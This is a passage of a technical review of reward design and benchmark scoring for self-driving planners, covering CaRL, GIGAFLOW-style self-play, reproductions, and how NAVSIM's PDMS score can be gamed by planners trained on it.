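A loophole is a way to earn reward through behaviour the designer did not want. To check for one, a designer takes a drive that shows the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the total reward of the two drives. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published work. They suspect that trial and error had removed them, since all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the model drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and training length used during tuning.

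In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found both problems in the reward of Roach, a popular planner for CARLA. The reward adds up terms for speed, position and heading, each comparing the car with a target from hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. CARLA's lights have long red phases and short green ones, and some models learned to wait through the green phase for the next red one. Most later stopped doing this, but a fully trained model still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up after passing it.

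CaRL replaces the sum with a single source of reward, progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in time step $t$, so a whole route earns at most 100 points and waiting earns none. The factors $p_{t,i}$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for lesser faults. Progress on the pavement or in oncoming lanes earns no reward, and the reward for progress above the speed limit shrinks with speed, reaching zero at 8 km/h over. If a one-second forecast shows the car overlapping with another road user, progress earns half the reward for the next 500 steps. A collision, a red-light violation or leaving the road ends the drive. The final deduction $T$ is 1 for collisions and red-light violations and 0 for everything else.

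The reward still contains some shaping by the audit's definition, because one factor falls as the car moves away from the middle of its lane. Without this factor, the model learned to drive but ignored lane markings.

Jaeger and colleagues trained planners with both rewards using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Each planner trained on 10 million samples and received the map and other road users' positions instead of images. The team measured the results by driving score, which *BLUE* (2026) defines as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, averaged over routes.

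| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small updates, the detailed hints in Roach's reward helped. With larger ones, the model got stuck standing still on many routes, which earns good marks for position and heading. The team suggests that averaging over more samples removes the random variation that would otherwise have got the model moving. With each reward at its better setting, CaRL's leads by only four points, which is within the variation between training runs. Its main advantage is that it works with large updates, which allow many simulators to run in parallel. With 300 million samples and 16,384 per update, the driving score rose from 31 to 64. The experiment changed the total number of samples and the number per update together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

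On the same 36 routes, Roach with its original settings scored 22, and PlanT, a planner trained by imitation, scored 62. CaRL collided with vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, scored 73 and collided with vehicles half as often as CaRL, but it receives information about the staged hazards in advance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that these routes lack CARLA's newer, harder scenarios. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. The best imitation planner scored 89.6 and 82.7, and the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1.

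Some systems still sum their reward terms. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) adds up terms for progress, lane position, heading, speed and collisions, and the self-play system GIGAFLOW randomly varies the weights of its terms during training. Jaeger and colleagues got their best nuPlan results, 93.9 and 93.1, by adding terms in the benchmark's proportions and doubling the training data. But they generally advise against adding terms, and a similar reward made driving worse in CARLA. On nuPlan, unlike in CARLA, the car starts at the human driver's speed and cannot simply stay still.

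### The halfway crash under CaRL's reward

A CaRL planner that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway along a route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points. A parked car earns 0, so CaRL's reward favours the crash and fails the test that seven of the nine audited rewards failed. On the 1 km training routes, the collision penalty $T$ equals the reward for 10 m of progress. For a planner that crashes once per million kilometres to score the same as a parked car, $T$ would have to be 100 million. Jaeger and colleagues keep $T$ small so that an untrained planner doesn't score worse for starting to drive than for staying parked, and they do not raise it later.

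The best possible model under this reward never crashes, because a completed route earns 100 points, so the failure does not mean that training teaches the car to crash. The 50 points from the first half do not affect what the model learns to do next, because the car has already earned them. From any point on the route, an immediate crash earns −1 and stopping earns 0.

The small penalty for a crash matters when the car has to weigh risk against delay. CaRL's training discounts reward by 1% for every tenth of a second. At 16.4 km/h, the planner's average speed in the CARLA test, all future progress on a 1 km route is then worth about 4.6 points. Waiting one second for a gap in traffic loses 0.44 points, and a crash loses 5.6. Pulling out at once would score better whenever the risk of a crash was below 8%, if these were the only losses. But CaRL also penalises close calls by halving the reward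 for 500 steps, which loses about 2.3 points even if nothing happens, so waiting is better whenever the forecast detects a conflict. Much of the incentive for caution therefore comes from a forecast that looks one second ahead and assumes constant speeds.

In nuPlan, a car can finish its route before the 15-second scene ends, and then it has little reward left to lose. Jaeger and colleagues found that planners drove aggressively to make early progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. The researchers added a bonus for every time step without a terminal failure, which makes up 60% of the possible reward. With this bonus, a parked car earns 60 points and a car that crashes halfway through the route and the scene earns 49.6, so this version passes the test. However, its indifference point is still only one crash per 0.76 routes.

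Two other recent rewards treat crashes differently. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision. The drive continues after a collision, so a car that crashes once and then reaches the goal scores 0.25, while a car that crashes and never gets there scores less than a parked one. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a 3.2-second segment with a collision a score of −5, however much progress the car made in it.

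A failed test is more serious when developers use the reward to choose between models or to decide whether a car should set out in fog. Under CaRL's reward, a model that always stops safely after 90% of the route earns 90 points, while one that crashes halfway on every tenth trip and completes the rest averages 94.9. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much an unfinished trip is worth. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward for progress gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the others, although most commuters would prefer the second.

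CaRL's results are also good only relative to other planners. On nuPlan with replayed traffic, its collision score was 97.4 out of 100, while an exact replay of the human drives scored 99.8. CaRL therefore collided in between 2% and 3% of the 15-second scenes, though some of these collisions were unavoidable because the other vehicles do not react.

Raising $T$ to 100 million would not by itself produce a model that crashes once per million kilometres. At the planner's test speed, CaRL's 300 million training samples amount to about 137,000 km of driving. A model that met the target would probably not crash at all over that distance, so there would be no crashes to penalise during training.

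## Self-play from rewards alone: GIGAFLOW and its successors

A team at Apple trained a planner called GIGAFLOW on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, about 12,000 times the distance used to train CaRL. Over that distance, a model that crashed once per million kilometres would crash about 1,600 times. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that one computer with eight graphics processors simulated this distance in under ten days, at less than $5 per million kilometres.

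GIGAFLOW learned without recordings of human drivers. In self-play, copies of the model drive all the surrounding vehicles, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the model does. The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The team made 128 map variants by stretching, skewing and mirroring eight towns from the CARLA simulator, which together have 136 km of road. Each road user had to get from a random starting point to a random destination, sometimes through waypoints. A single network controlled cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. It received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, along with lanes, road edges and traffic lights, but no images.

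### Reward terms and random weights

The reward adds up nine terms. A road user earns 1 point for each waypoint and for stopping at its destination. It loses points for collisions and for crossing a stop line at a red light:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -\big(\alpha_{\text{collision}} + 0.1\,|v|\big), \qquad R_{\text{red}} = -\alpha_{\text{red}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed in m/s. Other terms penalise leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and driving against the lane direction. A few small terms reward keeping to the lane and moving forward.

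At the start of each simulated drive, every road user gets its own random reward weights, with $\alpha_{\text{collision}}$ between 0 and 3, $\alpha_{\text{red}}$ between 0 and 1, and random values for most of the other terms. The network receives these weights as inputs, a method called reward conditioning, and learns to drive in whatever way earns the most reward under them. The same network can therefore drive cautiously in one car and run red lights in another. In each car, it receives only that car's weights, so it has no advance information about which nearby cars are reckless. After training, a developer chooses a driving style by setting the weights.

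The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is between 1 and 4 points, equal to the reward for reaching one to four waypoints. This is lenient judged by the indifference points in the previous section, but braking or waiting usually loses the model much less than a waypoint's reward, so a skilled model still scores highest by hardly ever crashing.

Red lights needed more care because discounting reduces the value of rewards that a car collects after waiting. GIGAFLOW discounts rewards by 0.1% for every 0.3 seconds. A car with 2 points still to collect loses 0.07 points by waiting 10 seconds and 0.36 by waiting a minute. With a red-light weight of 0.2, it would wait at a 10-second light but run a one-minute light. The team avoided this by limiting red lights to 10 seconds in training. They report that the model still waits at the much longer lights in some benchmarks, and they attribute this to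 the model reacting only to the current scene.

GIGAFLOW also deals with the problem that most driving is uneventful. The difference between an action's estimated result and a critic network's prediction of the total future reward is called the advantage, $\hat{A}$. The team discarded every sample for which

$$|\hat{A}| < 0.01\,\bar{A}_{\max}$$

where $\bar{A}_{\max}$ is a running average of the largest advantages. This removed about 80% of the samples, mostly orderly driving between junctions, and more than doubled the speed of training. In a shorter experiment, a model trained without the filter levelled off at a much lower score on one of the CARLA tests.

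### Results on the benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished model on three closed-loop benchmarks without adapting it to any of them. One of them, Waymax, is a simulator that starts from scenes recorded by Waymo's cars.

| Test | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier planner in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, score with reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA, driving score on the Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
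| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |
| Waymax, scenes in which the car left the road | 0.43% | 1.11% |

The nuPlan and Waymax results are better evidence of generalisation than the CARLA results, because these two benchmarks use maps of real cities and the model had trained only on synthetic towns, including distorted copies of the CARLA towns. The team watched all 187 collisions in Waymax's 44,097 scenes and judged that the model could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because a benchmark vehicle swerved into the model's car or the scene began with a collision.

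The paper's summary overstates the result by describing these tests as driving "amidst human drivers". The scenes start from recorded positions, but the other vehicles then follow versions of IDM's car-following rules.

### 17.5 years between incidents

GIGAFLOW's best-known result is an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or about 3 million km, between incidents, defined as collisions or departures from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with human drivers, who had one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

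The traffic in this test was unusually easy to drive in. The same model drove all 50 vehicles in each world, with its reward weights set for cautious driving, including the maximum collision weight. The team removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, used CARLA's regular traffic lights, and made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side to the others. All road users were between 2 and 5.5 m long and at least 1.5 m wide, so there were no pedestrians, ordinary bicycles or buses. The average speed was about 20 km/h.

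The result shows that the model can drive for a very long time among careful copies of itself, which is useful for simulating traffic, but it doesn't give a crash rate for driving among people. The human figures come from mixed traffic at higher speeds, though the national figure leaves out many minor collisions that are never reported to the police.

### The Tartu reproduction

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's approach at the University of Tartu, with the aim of eventually driving a real car in that city. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Their reward has similar terms and random weights:

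$$R_{\text{waypoint}} = 0.25, \qquad R_{\text{collision}} = -C_{\text{collision}}\,(1 + 0.1\,v), \qquad R_{\text{red}} = -C_{\text{red}}$$

Both weights lie between 0 and 1. In GIGAFLOW the speed part of the collision penalty applies whatever the driver's weight, so even the most reckless driver, whose weight is zero, loses a point for a crash at 10 m/s, while in the Tartu version that driver loses nothing.

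The team trained two small networks, a Transformer and a simpler Deep Sets network. The table shows their results on CARLA's Longest6 routes, with violations given per kilometre.

| Planner | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions with vehicles | Red lights | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | 92 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Tartu, Transformer | 23 | 67% | 0.10 | 2.82 | 0.64 |
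| Tartu, Deep Sets | 18 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, but it broke traffic rules far more often. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 of its red-light violations and found that in about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction, but the training reward penalised only touching the stop line while the light was red.

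In the other 16%, or about 18 cases, the car avoided the penalty for crossing the line at a red light. The penalised line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and continued through the red light. At the maximum values of the published weights, which the team used for testing, crossing the line incurs a penalty of 1 point, while driving against the direction of a lane incurs about 0.25 points per second. A detour of less than about four seconds therefore incurs a smaller penalty than crossing the line, although it puts the car in front of oncoming traffic.

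The stop-sign violations come from an omission in the reward. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there, so the team gave no penalty for driving over either kind of line. In 62% of 117 inspected violations, the model drove past the sign when it had nobody to give way to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The reward penalised collisions, so the model learned to stop for traffic, but it had no incentive to stop for a sign.

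Tests on the Tartu map show the same pattern, which unfamiliar roads can't explain there. In 63 scenes, two copies of the model were on a collision course, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the team hid the stop lines from the model, which car went first changed in only one scene. At pedestrian crossings, the model stopped for 39% of the people waiting at the kerb. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of cases.

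Other differences between the two projects could explain much of the gap in scores. The Tartu networks have about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's total, although early experiments with larger networks brought little improvement. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the Deep Sets network on 630, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. The Tartu models also had not trained on CARLA's roads, and the team suspects that this is why they sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns. Unfamiliar roads can't be the whole explanation, because Waymax's maps were new to both projects and the Transformer still collided in 2.20% of scenes there, five times GIGAFLOW's rate.

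Sisask and colleagues don't know why GIGAFLOW's model ran almost no red lights. Its published penalties for red lights and for driving against the lane are close to Tartu's, so it should have had similar incentives to use the oncoming lane. They also note that the GIGAFLOW paper is inconsistent about stop lines. The main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed definition covers only red lights.

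### Collisions with unfamiliar traffic

Both projects trained their models among copies of themselves, which can hide a fault. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road without lane markings. If every copy has learned to move left, nobody crashes, and the reward is the same as if every copy had learned to move right. But a model that moves left would crash among human drivers who move right.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, using a benchmark called BehaviorBench. They trained planners by self-play with fixed reward weights for up to 100 billion steps, about a tenth of GIGAFLOW's training, and tested them in 1,000 scenes that require interaction with others, such as merges and unprotected turns. A planner rewarded only for reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road caused almost no collisions among copies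 of itself, but roughly ten times as many among IDM vehicles. The collision rate among IDM vehicles did not fall steadily during training. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping increased the difference between the two settings.

The team also scored several planners in different kinds of traffic. A planner scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. SMART is a model trained to imitate recorded traffic.

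| Planner | Among self-play drivers | Among IDM vehicles | Among SMART vehicles | Among replayed human drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59 | 45 | 47 | 37 |
| IDM | 21 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| PDM-Closed | 29 | 24 | 30 | 21 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play as a backup | 74 | 57 | 63 | 52 |

These scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than the collision rates. The self-play planner scored 32% higher among self-play drivers than among IDM vehicles, but the rule-based IDM planner, which can't have adapted to either, scored 36% higher. Self-play drivers apparently make the scenes easier for other planners too, perhaps because they are good at avoiding collisions that someone else would have caused. This may also explain part of the difference in collision rates. Despite its losses, the self-play planner beat the two purely rule-based planners in every kind of traffic on these scenes. On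 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, which require less negotiation, PDM-Closed scored higher than the self-play planner in the four kinds of traffic shown here but lower in the other four, which consist of drivers trained with reward conditioning.

### What random weights add, and what they cost

Distelzweig and colleagues regard GIGAFLOW's reward conditioning as an effective answer to this problem, and here is a simple example of how it could work. Suppose that going first at a junction saves time worth 0.05 points and a collision loses 4 points. Going first without checking is worthwhile if fewer than about 1.2% of other drivers fail to give way. Identical copies that always give way never cause such a collision, so the model learns not to check. If 5% of drivers don't give way, the expected loss is 0.20 points, four times the gain, and the model does better by waiting until the other car has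 visibly slowed down.

GIGAFLOW's traffic contains many such drivers. Some have a low collision weight, up to 5% occasionally can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The Tartu team confirmed that random weights change how cars behave. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs should include one.

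The method needs a lot of training because the model has to learn many driving styles and how to respond to all of them. As Distelzweig and colleagues point out, the developer also has to choose a range for every weight instead of a single value. The developer then has to pick the weights for the finished car, and a poor choice can make an otherwise careful model run red lights.

Random weights also vary only the strength of terms already in the reward. The Tartu drivers had different weights for collisions and discomfort, but their reward had no term for right of way. That may be why the model learned to avoid collisions at stop lines without learning who should go first. BehaviorBench's main comparison shows this problem but does not test random weights as a solution, because it includes no planner that uses them.

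### OpenGigaflow, TerraZero and DriveZero

Three later projects report that large-scale training without human demonstrations can match GIGAFLOW's benchmark results. OpenGigaflow comes from the car-parts maker Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report that it equals GIGAFLOW's scores after training only on CARLA maps, and that training runs on one graphics processor instead of eight. They built on PufferDrive, the simulator used in Tartu, and say that earlier open-source work lacked the necessary scale and several critical features. Their results make it more likely that the Tartu results come from that team's set-up than from a flaw in self-play itself.

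In *TerraZero*, from the simulation company Applied Intuition, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) object that GIGAFLOW trained on variants of a few synthetic maps, used the same vehicle physics for every type of road user, and left out hazards such as roadworks and crashed cars. Their simulator uses real maps from Waymo and nuPlan as well as CARLA towns, and adds construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross without warning. Scripted vehicles drive among the copies of the model, and the model trains against a population of different drivers so that it can't rely on everyone behaving as it does. They report that a single trained model ranks first on both nuPlan's standard test and interPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenes. Since nuPlan's cities are among the available training maps, these results may be weaker evidence of how the model drives on unfamiliar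 roads than GIGAFLOW's were.

*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) turns driving logs into interactive scenes and trains a planner in them by reinforcement learning, rather than by copying the recorded driver. When it also searched over possible actions while driving, the planner scored an average of 93.57 across three sets of nuPlan scenes, with both replayed and reactive traffic. It scored higher than a replay of the human drives on all three sets.

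These results are evidence that self-play planners can drive among vehicles other than their own copies. The reactive vehicles in nuPlan follow IDM, and GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 among them, while BehaviorBench's self-play planner scored only 67. But nuPlan is an easy test of interaction. Distelzweig and colleagues show that following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve it, and PDM-Closed, which does little more than that, scores 92. InterPlan is harder, but it also uses IDM traffic. High scores on both therefore show that a planner can handle one predictable type of driver. BehaviorBench's eight types of traffic would test more directly whether it can handle others.

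### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Another way to prevent private conventions is to keep the model close to human behaviour while it plays against itself. *SHRED* (2026) names two methods that do this, HR-PPO and SPACeR. SPACeR compares the drivers' behaviour during training with a reference model. A general form of such an objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

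The second term grows as the model $\pi$ takes actions that are unlikely under the reference model $\pi_{\text{human}}$, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight. On the narrow road, suppose the reference model assigns a 99% probability to moving right. The divergence is then 0.01 for always moving right and 4.6 for always moving left. Both habits earn the same driving reward, so even a very small $\beta$ makes moving right the better choice.

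The anchor could also supply rules that are hard to write as a reward. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way at a stop line, and suggest learning such behaviour from human data. Wu and colleagues object that HR-PPO's imitation term ties the model to recorded driving, and that SPACeR needs a separate reference model. They report that TerraZero, which uses no human demonstrations, simulates traffic about as realistically as the best anchored method.

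GIGAFLOW only partly resembles human traffic. It scored 0.62 on Waymo's realism test, compared with 0.72 for human drives, about 0.66 for the best imitation model in the comparison, and 0.50 for a simulation in which nobody moves. GIGAFLOW did well on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and worst on matching human driving speeds.

### From object lists to cameras

GIGAFLOW and the Tartu models receive a list of objects, while a real car has to find those objects with its sensors. GIGAFLOW's simulator adds some noise and shows each driver only the 20 nearest road users, but it doesn't hide anyone behind walls or vehicles. A child behind a parked van is therefore visible to the model in training, and the model gets no reward for slowing down beside a van with nobody behind it. Raising the collision penalty wouldn't teach the car to be careful where it can't see. Sisask and colleagues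 plan to add hidden objects and detection errors for this reason.

DriveZero trains a planner on object lists with reinforcement learning, then uses it as a teacher for a second model, which learns to reproduce the planner's paths from camera images alone. Wang reports leading results for the camera model on NAVSIM and HUGSIM. The teacher can demonstrate manoeuvres that no human driver recorded, but copying it brings back a weakness of imitation. If the teacher brakes for something missing from the camera images, the student is trained on nearly identical images with different target paths, much as garage was at the traffic island.

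Developers can also run self-play with images from the start. *Pictura* (2026) presents a simulator that draws the scene from each driver's position, fast enough for large-scale training. A pedestrian behind a van is missing from the image, so the model can learn to slow down from the resulting collisions. The images are still simplified drawings, so a model trained on them faces another distribution shift when it receives images from a real camera.

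## A benchmark score as the training target: NAVSIM

DriveZero, DriveSafer and DrivoR each test a camera model on NAVSIM, a benchmark designed to score a plan by its consequences instead of its distance from a human path. Many developers now also train their planners on that score, so a high result can mean that a planner drives well or that it has learned what the formula rewards.

### How NAVSIM scores a four-second plan

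The scenes come from nuPlan's recordings. For each scene, the planner receives up to 1.5 seconds of past sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. It returns a path for the next four seconds. A controller then drives a simulated car along this path, setting the steering and acceleration ten times a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner cannot respond to events during the simulation, so NAVSIM is an open-loop test.

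*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the predictive driver model score (PDMS) as

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | The car does not cause a collision; some crashes do not count, such as those while it is standing still | 1; 0.5 after hitting a static object; 0 after hitting a road user |
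| DAC, drivable area compliance | The car stays on the drivable area | 1 or 0 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, relative to what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | At no moment would the car soon hit someone if it kept its speed and heading | 1 or 0 |
| C, comfort | Acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits | 1 or 0 |

A plan with no collision or road departure, full comfort, a safe time to collision and a progress of 0.8 scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. If it makes full progress but has an unsafe time to collision, it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.583, the same as a safe plan that makes no progress. A plan that hits a road user or leaves the road scores zero. Researchers average the score over all scenes and usually multiply it by 100.

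With these weights, raising progress from 0.9 to 1 lifts a safe plan's score from 0.958 to 1. If nothing else changed, a planner maximising its expected score would therefore accept a collision risk of up to 4% to make that progress. Risky plans often fail the time-to-collision check as well, which lowers the risk such a planner would accept, but the penalty for a crash is still small relative to the reward for progress, as it was in many of the hand-written rewards that Knox and colleagues audited.

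NAVSIM excludes scenes in which keeping the current speed and heading scored above 0.8. On the remaining 12,146 test scenes, that rule scores 20.6. A network that receives only the car's own motion and the command scores 65.6, while camera models trained by imitation score about 84, so a planner without cameras cannot compete on NAVSIM as it could on nuScenes.

The recorded human drives score 94.8. They get full marks for collisions, road compliance and time to collision, partly because the designers also removed scenes in which the human scored below 0.8. They lose almost all of the other 5.2 points on progress, where they average 87.5% because PDM-Closed could have gone further.

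To check the score, the designers ran 151 planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. For each of the five types of planner, PDMS matched the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. But the learned planners used two designs older than PDMS, so the check could not show whether PDMS would still match closed-loop results once developers trained planners on it.

### Training on the score

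The scoring program can evaluate any plan in a training scene, including plans that no human drove. In the usual approach, as described in *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), developers group 700,000 recorded paths into 8,192 typical ones, score each of these in every training scene, and train a network to predict the scores. The planner then drives the path with the highest predicted score. Hydra-MDP, which combined predicted scores with an imitation score, won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge and scored 91.3 on the test scenes. *FlowR2A* instead trains a model to generate paths for a requested score. It reports that high-scoring paths tend to lie at the edge of what the collision and road rules allow. In an early version, requesting a higher score made the results worse because the generated paths broke those rules.

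Other developers use PDMS as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers can also leave the network unchanged and have the system search for a plan with a higher predicted score as the car drives.

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, trained a planner called DriveSTA on bent and stretched versions of each recorded path. About half of these alternatives scored 100 and a third scored zero. The team then screened them for safety. In 55% of the scenes where any alternatives remained, at least one outscored the human drive. When the human drive scored below 95, it almost always lost points for making too little progress.

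With additional synthetic scenes, DriveSTA reached 95.6, above the human score. It scored 93.4 for progress, compared with 87.5 for the human drivers, but its collision score of 99.3 means it caused a collision in at least about 85 test scenes, while the human drivers caused none. A model that beats the human score on NAVSIM therefore does not necessarily drive more safely than people. Rao and colleagues report the best result each training run achieved on the test scenes, which makes their figures somewhat optimistic.

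### What PDMS leaves out

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined how this happens with driving scores. They write the score of a plan $u$ as

$$S(u) = G\big(h(m(T(u)))\big)$$

The controller $T$ turns the plan into motion, $m$ measures that motion, $h$ converts the measurements into terms such as comfort, and $G$ combines the terms. A change in the plan does not affect the score if any of these steps removes it.

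PDMS has no term for driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues shifted route-following paths sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m without changing their speeds. In 42 pairs, both the original and shifted paths avoided collisions, stayed on the drivable area, made almost equal progress and scored the same for time to collision and comfort. The shifted paths ran against the lane direction for an average of 8.80 m, but the average PDMS differed by only 0.002 points out of 100. If driving in the correct direction had been a multiplier, as staying on the drivable area is, the shifted paths would have scored 80 points lower on average.

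To find out whether planners trained on PDMS use this gap, Zhu and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning with a reward based on PDMS. All the models in the table build on vision-language models, and ReCogDrive comes in versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Heading jitter measures how much a planned path zigzags.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
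|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Both versions of ReCogDrive gained about 4 PDMS points but got worse on all three measures that PDMS leaves out. The score for driving direction fell by only about one point, and in Qwen-Drive the drop is within the statistical uncertainty. Zigzagging changed much more and roughly tripled in ReCogDrive.

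NoRD improved on every measure in the table. It started from a much lower score, so it may have had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of human paths, which could prevent odd plans, but nobody has tested either explanation by changing one thing at a time. The average of a single term can also mislead. NoRD's progress score rose by 9 points although its plans became slightly slower and shorter. A plan that crashes or leaves the road gets no credit for progress, and NoRD avoided both in 92% of scenes after reinforcement learning, compared with 82% before. Among the plans that avoided both, progress hardly changed.

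Searching for a better score can have the same side effect as training on it. A method called TOAD leaves DrivoR's network unchanged and varies the plan to raise its predicted PDMS. On 450 difficult scenes, one round of search raised the actual PDMS of the top-ranked plan by 0.8 points but lowered its direction score from 94 to 91. To get the plan it drives, TOAD adds penalties for discomfort and for moving far from the network's own proposals. These kept the direction score at 93 after ten rounds.

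### Thresholds and the controller

PDMS includes comfort only as a pass or fail. Across the planners that Zhu and colleagues tested, 0.14% of plans failed the comfort check. For DiffusionDrive, its successor DiffusionDriveV2 and the human drives, the comfort measure closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit. Driving could therefore become more than twice as harsh in a typical scene before the comfort score changed.

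Thresholds also produce ties. DiffusionDriveV2 generates 800 candidate plans per scene, and in 274 of the 450 difficult scenes several candidates shared the highest PDMS. On average, about 147 plans tied in these scenes, ranging from smooth paths to strong zigzags. A finer comfort scale would separate some of them, but DiffusionDriveV2 would still score higher than DiffusionDrive. It kept 65% to 98% of its lead when Zhu and colleagues tried three such scales.

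The controller hides more of a plan's roughness than the thresholds do, because the score depends on the simulated car's motion and a controller cannot follow every kink in a plan. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive model's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². In another test, smoothing DiffusionDriveV2's planned positions removed at least 70% of the zigzagging but changed PDMS by less than one point. Training on PDMS therefore barely rewards smooth plans. Rough plans do no harm as long as the car's controller smooths them, and Zhu and colleagues accept that it is not a fault of the benchmark when a planner and controller work well together.

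### Gains that depend on the controller

To see what happens without the smoothing, Zhu and colleagues ran the planners in WorldEngine, a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. They used 288 scenes from a set on which another planner had failed. Each planner made a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one condition, NAVSIM's controller drove the car, and in the other, called playback, the simulator put the car exactly where the plan placed it. The table gives the PDMS of these drives before and after reinforcement learning or, for TOAD, without and with search.

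| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved every planner with the controller, but made ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive much worse with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller, but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

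The damage builds up over repeated planning. When the simulator kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, replacing the controller with playback changed the score of the version trained with reinforcement learning by only half a point. With replanning, the speed that one plan sets for half a second ahead becomes the car's actual speed at the start of the next plan. In an earlier playback run, 83% of this version's plans had the car slowing down after that half second, but the next plan usually set a higher speed for the same moment, so the car didn't slow down. In one scene it accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

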